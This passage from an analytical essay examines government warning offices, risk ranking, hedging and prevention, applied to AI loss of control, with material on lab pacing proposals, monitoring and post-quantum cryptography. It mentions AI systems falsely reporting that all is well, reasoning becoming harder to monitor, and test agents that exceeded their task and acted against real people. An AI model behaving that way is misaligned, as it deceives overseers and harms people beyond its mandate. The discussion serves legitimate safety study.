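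The National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group, which produced the long-range *Global Trends* reports, reportedly closed in 2025. Proctor notes that Allen's old post no longer exists either. Clarke and Eddy's office would be just as easy to close if it were created only by a president's order. Creating it by law would protect it better, though Congress could not make a president listen to it.

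A British proposal deals more directly with who has to act. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a chief risk officer with the power to assign each risk to a government minister and hold that minister to account. *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (Ord, 2021) recommends eight small units inside departments to manage extreme risks from day to day. The chief risk officer would oversee them, and an independent institute with a staff of 13 would check the work and advise. Ord put the cost of a minimal version at £8.26 million a year. About half would pay for staff and the rest would fund the first changes. The AI unit would have three officials and cost £260,000.

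Ord's plan addresses diffusion of responsibility, because a minister who has formally accepted a risk can't easily claim it was somebody else's job. It also starts from a different diagnosis than Clarke and Eddy's. Britain already had a national register of risks, but the last edition before Covid-19 put the possible deaths from emerging infectious diseases at up to 100, and nobody had the job of making sure that departments' plans were adequate. Ord's officer would have that job, while Clarke and Eddy's office would mostly look for dangers missing from such a register. A government could use both. The British officer would still depend on political support, as Ord recognises by asking for somebody very senior. Holding a minister to account also wouldn't produce a solution to a danger that nobody knows how to prevent.

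### Garber's objections

Larry Garber complains that "Warnings" offers no way to rank its dangers against those from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, which already take up most of senior security officials' time. He finds this surprising because both authors served on the National Security Council's staff. This gap is serious because an office that only adds to the list of worries makes agenda inertia worse.

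Ord's estimates show what a ranking might look like and why people would dispute it. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 1,000,000 from an asteroid or comet. By these estimates, AI deserves far more attention than asteroids, even if Ord has overestimated the danger from AI a thousandfold. But the estimates are rough judgements, and they count only catastrophes from which humanity would never recover. The risk of a war that killed ten million people would barely affect them, so a president couldn't use them to decide how to divide his time between AI and Russia.

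For AI, at least, the choice is less stark than Garber's contrast implies. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management belong at the core of a competitive national AI strategy. A paper on superintelligence that RAND published in September 2026 also covers both concerns. RAND's page *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* describes it as being about how the United States can secure a geopolitical advantage and cope with deep uncertainty. If an AI system that its makers can't control would also be a disaster in a contest with China, the office would not have to persuade anyone to worry less about China.

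The people who think up the dangers should probably not also rank them. Proctor says that warning requires attention to what is possible, while most analysts learn to look for what is most likely, and he doubts that many people can switch between the two at will. The office could work out how a disaster might happen, then have separate forecasters estimate its probability and the damage it would do. This would stop the office from judging its own work. It would also keep sceptical forecasters from dismissing an outlandish idea before anybody had thought it through.

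Garber also doubts that human Cassandras will remain practical once machines can issue credible and timely warnings. His examples are failing infrastructure, natural disasters and health emergencies, all of which provide plenty of past data to learn from. An AI system could have examined far more images of the Iraqi border than Allen's colleagues could, and a warning office should use such tools. But in 1990 officials had the images and explained them away. They would still have disbelieved an earlier warning unless the system could also show why the Arab leaders were wrong.

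AI is less suited to watching for danger when the danger is AI itself. People could investigate an AI system's report that another system was deceiving its operators, but they would need independent evidence before relying on a report that all was well, because an untrustworthy system might give the same report. Human experts would still have to decide which assurances to accept. Garber himself wants people to keep a leading role, so that human values remain part of the decision.

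His complaint about international governance is harder to answer. Clarke ends his essay in The Penn Gazette by calling for a system to identify Cassandras "nationally and globally", but the office he describes would serve only the US president. It could warn the president about a dangerous AI project in another country but could not stop it. Ord would at least put a unit for extreme risks in the British foreign ministry, and he suggests that Britain campaign for a treaty on risks to humanity's future.

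### Which AI dangers have no owner?

In 2017, Clarke and Eddy could reasonably treat AI as a danger that the US government was neglecting. By 2026, AI as a whole no longer fits the mandate they proposed for the office, which would have to look for the parts that do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) lists existing risks that AI makes worse, including cyberattacks, manipulation through synthetic media, and the spread of chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Most of these clearly belong with existing agencies, since the government had people working on nuclear proliferation and cyberattacks long before AI complicated their work.

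Loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that its operators can no longer correct, has no older version that a department was already responsible for. Government institutes test AI models for dangerous behaviour, but testing does not by itself make them responsible for responding to the danger. A useful way to judge responsibility is to ask whether a particular official has the authority to order a response and would be blamed for failing to do so. By that standard, there could still be no one responsible for loss of control in the United States. This is an inference from the mandate Clarke and Eddy proposed, and they did not address the situation in 2026.

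Another candidate comes from the book itself. Clarke and Eddy expected AI programs that run telecommunications, commerce and infrastructure to interact in ways nobody had planned. Each of these industries has its own regulators, but a failure that started in one and spread to another might be no regulator's responsibility. A team with a mandate to look across departments would be well suited to this kind of problem.

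Finding the experts would be harder than Clarke and Eddy's design assumes. Their cadre would come from cabinet agencies, but many of the people best placed to notice a dangerous AI system work for the companies that build it. The office could encourage dissent among civil servants and still not help an engineer who feared dismissal or a lawsuit. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) recommends suitably designed disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours to shield researchers from some of the legal risk of investigating AI systems. To learn about AI dangers in time, the office would need protections like these at least as much as the power to assign tasks to the CIA.

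The office would also need a rule for when to stop monitoring an issue. If it persuaded the president to make one department responsible for loss of control, it would have to drop the subject under a strict reading of its mandate, even if the department only commissioned a study. The office should keep monitoring the issue until the department's response is proportionate to the danger.

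## Surveillance, hedging and prevention applied to AI

An official who believes a warning still has to decide how much to do about it. Clarke and Eddy offer four kinds of response: surveillance, hedging, mitigation and prevention. Surveillance means choosing signs of an approaching threat in advance and watching for them. They model it on the "indications and warning" work of intelligence agencies. A hedge is a limited step that keeps a full response possible. Mitigation reduces the damage a disaster does, and prevention stops the disaster from happening.

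In New Orleans before Katrina, surveillance would have meant inspecting the levees regularly and updating the storm-surge models. The city could have hedged by designing stronger levees and buying the land for them. Providing buses for residents without cars would have mitigated the harm from a flood, and building the stronger levees would have prevented one. Each of these steps usually takes more money and commitment than the one before. A government can cancel an inspection programme after a year, but it can't recover money spent on building levees.

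All of these responses require persuasion. Clarke and Eddy want a strategy for winning over reluctant decision-makers, the people who control budgets, the public and other countries. More ambitious responses require persuading more people. One agency head can approve a monitoring programme, while preventing superintelligence would take the agreement of foreign governments. Peter McCluskey, writing at Bayesian Investor, advises anyone tempted to become a Cassandra to work on how they deliver the warning as well as on the evidence. He adds that if the warning succeeds, people will play down the danger the warner helped avert.

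### When a small step is enough

A genuine hedge can look like satisficing, since both are small steps against a large danger. Size alone can't distinguish them, because most hedges are deliberately too small for the danger. A better test is whether officials can say what the step will make possible later, what evidence would call for more, and who would then act. Clarke and Eddy do not spell out this test, but their statement that governments must "make transparent and explicit decisions about how to deal with the risk" suggests it. A study can pass the test if a decision depends on its result.

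An invented example shows when a small step is the right one. Suppose a warning has a 7.5 percent chance of being right, like the flagged warning in the earlier illustration, and the disaster would cost 100. A hedge costs 1 and would avert 40 of the loss, so its expected benefit is 0.075 × 40 = 3, for a net gain of 2. Prevention costs 20 and would avert 90, so its expected benefit is 6.75, for a net loss of 13.25. The same method works with other figures.

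| Response | Cost | Loss averted if the warning is right | Net gain at 7.5% | Net gain at 38% | Net gain at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 1 | 40 | 2 | 14.2 | 23 |
| Prevention | 20 | 90 | −13.25 | 14.2 | 34 |

If p is the probability that the warning is right, prevention beats the hedge when 90p − 20 is greater than 40p − 1, so p must be above 38 percent. Prevention beats doing nothing when p is above about 22 percent, but the hedge is still better than prevention between 22 and 38 percent.

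Surveillance is meant to show in time when the probability passes 38 percent. By Bayes' rule, a single sign could raise it that far from 7.5 percent only if the sign were about seven and a half times as likely to appear if the warning is right as if it is wrong. Three independent signs, each twice as likely if the warning is right, would also be enough. If a perfectly reliable sign always came in time, a government that had already hedged could add prevention only when it was needed. It would then spend 20 more to save 50 more, which is worth 0.075 × 30 = 2.25 on average, so it should pay at most 2.25 for surveillance here.

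Climate researchers have reached similar conclusions about catastrophes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. In *Responding to Threats of Climate Change Mega-Catastrophes*, Kousky, Rostapshova and colleagues (2010) recommend investing early in emissions cuts, geoengineering and adaptation together, because nobody knows which will be needed and each yields less as spending on it rises. They also cite a finding that predicting a disruption to ocean currents earlier and more confidently could be worth far more than the necessary observation system would cost, but they warn that a timely signal may be hard to detect.

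### Yudkowsky's objection to waiting

Yudkowsky told Clarke and Eddy that by the time anyone knows superintelligence is near, it will be too late to do anything. He said that once an AI system starts to look as if it might be smarter than people, one that is far smarter "is not very far away". Clarke and Eddy describe a "wait and see" approach to AI as a form of satisficing.

If Yudkowsky is right, two assumptions of the example fail. The first is that evidence arrives while prevention is still possible. Surveillance is worth half as much if the sign comes in time in only half of cases, and nothing if it always comes too late. The second is that a hedge would save 40 of the 100. A hedge against extinction would save nothing, because nobody would be left to benefit. Prevention then only has to be better than doing nothing, so the threshold falls from 38 to about 22 percent.

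Extinction is also far worse than an ordinary disaster. If the loss were 1,000 and prevention would avert 900 of it for the same price of 20, the threshold would be about 2.2 percent, and a 7.5 percent chance would already justify prevention. But anyone can raise the stakes by predicting extinction, even without good evidence, and giving up superintelligence would cost much more than 20 if it could have cured the diseases of ageing. Higher stakes also do not solve the problem of timing.

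Military planners know this problem. In the Army War College podcast *The fallacy of unambiguous warning*, a researcher named Copple discusses how Egypt deceived Israeli intelligence analysts, who expected an unambiguous warning, before the Yom Kippur War of 1973. He says confirmation that a warning was right normally comes as an attack.

Officials could avoid waiting for confirmation by choosing an indicator early and tying it to a binding action. Once they saw that a model had reached an agreed level, set well below the dangerous one, they would have to act, even without knowing that superintelligence was near. Governments seldom do this. The Cipher Brief's *Why correct intelligence often fails* observes that the people who receive warnings often lack a decision tree, a planned sequence of preventive moves and a named person in charge.

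AI companies have taken some of these steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with only basic technical training make biological weapons. The frameworks also link test results to decisions about developing or releasing a model. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI initially limited the model's most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers but still planned a broad release. The threshold affected OpenAI's actions, but the company set it, judged the result and chose the response itself.

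Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed shared limits for several AI companies. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next, averaged over a large sample. More capable models usually have a lower loss.

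In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company. He published its loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Companies can shift the figure by changing how they train or test. A limit would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

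OpenAI's older models show how much the first drawback matters. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. By Kaplan's figures, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3.

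Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, raise other problems in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that gave the letter Z no chance of appearing would have an infinite loss, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Researchers would also keep discovering better training methods while the limit held. Somebody could steal those methods, or a company could use them all at once when the limit ended. Pachocki also does not say who would judge whether a company has complied.

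Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because an imperfect standard can improve and a delay is useful unless faster progress afterwards outweighs it. But one of their worries supports Yudkowsky. They think existing models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning and similar methods to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build something smarter despite the limit. Tying an action to an indicator avoids the delay while officials argue over what the evidence means. This helps only if the indicator tracks the danger and the limit is low enough, and nobody knows how low it needs to be.

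### Who is watching AI?

In 2017, Clarke and Eddy wrote that no supranational organisation could track all the efforts to build superintelligence, many of them covert, let alone predict which would succeed. Governments and independent groups now watch these efforts much more closely, though mostly one country or company at a time.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models for three years, and does not seek the power to impose requirements on developers. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. The institute also measures how far openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones at hacking. It put the gap at four to seven months for two recent models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared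 with six to ten months through most of 2025. This surveillance needs no cooperation from the developer, but it can be done only after a model is released.

Testing AI for dangerous capabilities can be dangerous. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. By October it could resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

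The American counterpart, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. Clarke and Eddy's National Warning Office would face the same tension, since closeness to the White House would help its warnings get heard but also make them easier to suppress. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White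 House has not released it.

Independent groups fill some of the gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index that merges many benchmarks into one score (*The Epoch Brief*, November 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studies whether AI can speed up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models' visible reasoning, which people use to check what a model is doing, is also becoming a less reliable signal.

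Outsiders can learn more from inside a company, but the company may then control what they publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. A government relying on the published version would have to trust METR's judgement or ask to see the redacted evidence.

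Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since reported how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its own risk teams'. Kaplan also wants companies to combine several measures and share the data. These indicators would not have been available to anyone in 2017. But they cover only companies that choose to take part, and a covert project would not, so Clarke and Eddy's remark still holds on that point.

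### A hedge that paid off

Cryptography has a recent example of a hedge, although the example is not Clarke and Eddy's. Much of the encryption that protects the internet depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve some of them. The US standards agency NIST therefore prepared "post-quantum" standards based on different problems before anyone had built such a machine.

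NIST's post-quantum standards turned out to be useful against another danger. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some current cryptography while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose, and they are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the NIST standards. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

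This case includes every part of Clarke and Eddy's scheme except mitigation. The new standards were the hedge, the tests on unreleased models were surveillance, and replacing the old cryptography is prevention. The new standards made fast replacement possible, because without them the companies would have found the weaknesses with no replacement ready. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

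Starting early also mattered because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, which they could read later if they learned to break the encryption, and some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure afterwards, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. Switching later will not protect messages that an adversary has already copied. Even before the companies' announcement, an executive order had moved the deadline for US federal agencies to complete the change from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

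The hedge is not perfect. A few days before the joint announcement, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto reports that the method poses no practical threat but has left the company somewhat less confident in the standards over the long run. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers had used an AI model in July to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Building systems that can change algorithms quickly is therefore a safer hedge than trusting any single replacement.

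The timing was also lucky. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July that there could not be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing its cryptography and could test the replacements. The exception, he said, would be if AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on, which would leave them with nothing to switch to.

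### Hedges against loss of control

Loss of control is closer to that exception, because nobody has a tested replacement ready. A hedge could still be worthwhile if it made timely prevention more likely. In the earlier example, suppose the hedge does not directly avert any of the loss. Timely prevention is then worth 0.075 × (90 − 20) = 5.25. A hedge that raised the chance of acting in time from 20 to 60 percent would be worth 0.4 × 5.25 = 2.1, for a net gain of 1.1 if it cost 1.

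The cheapest option is to develop the means of slowing AI without yet deciding to use them. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop these means. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) discuss the letter in *How to pace the US frontier* and suggest that the United States could start by slowing its own companies. They argue that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. Meeting the letter's request would mainly require money for research and diplomatic effort. This response would become satisficing if governments paid for the tools but never decided under what conditions they would use them.

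A more expensive option would restrict how AI companies use their computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use it, with an independent auditor checking the figures, and then move most of it away from research that makes AI more capable. In their example, a company devotes 64 percent of its computing power to such research. Under a 15 percent cap, it would have to move about three-quarters of that to other work, such as serving customers or safety research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They do not expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to adopt a more durable policy. The cap is easier to accept because companies could reverse the change quickly, but that also makes it easier to abandon.

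Pachocki's shared limits are a third candidate. Companies would have to give up or postpone some of their most capable models and reveal figures they normally keep secret. Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. He judged the need for shared safety measures urgent enough to outweigh this.
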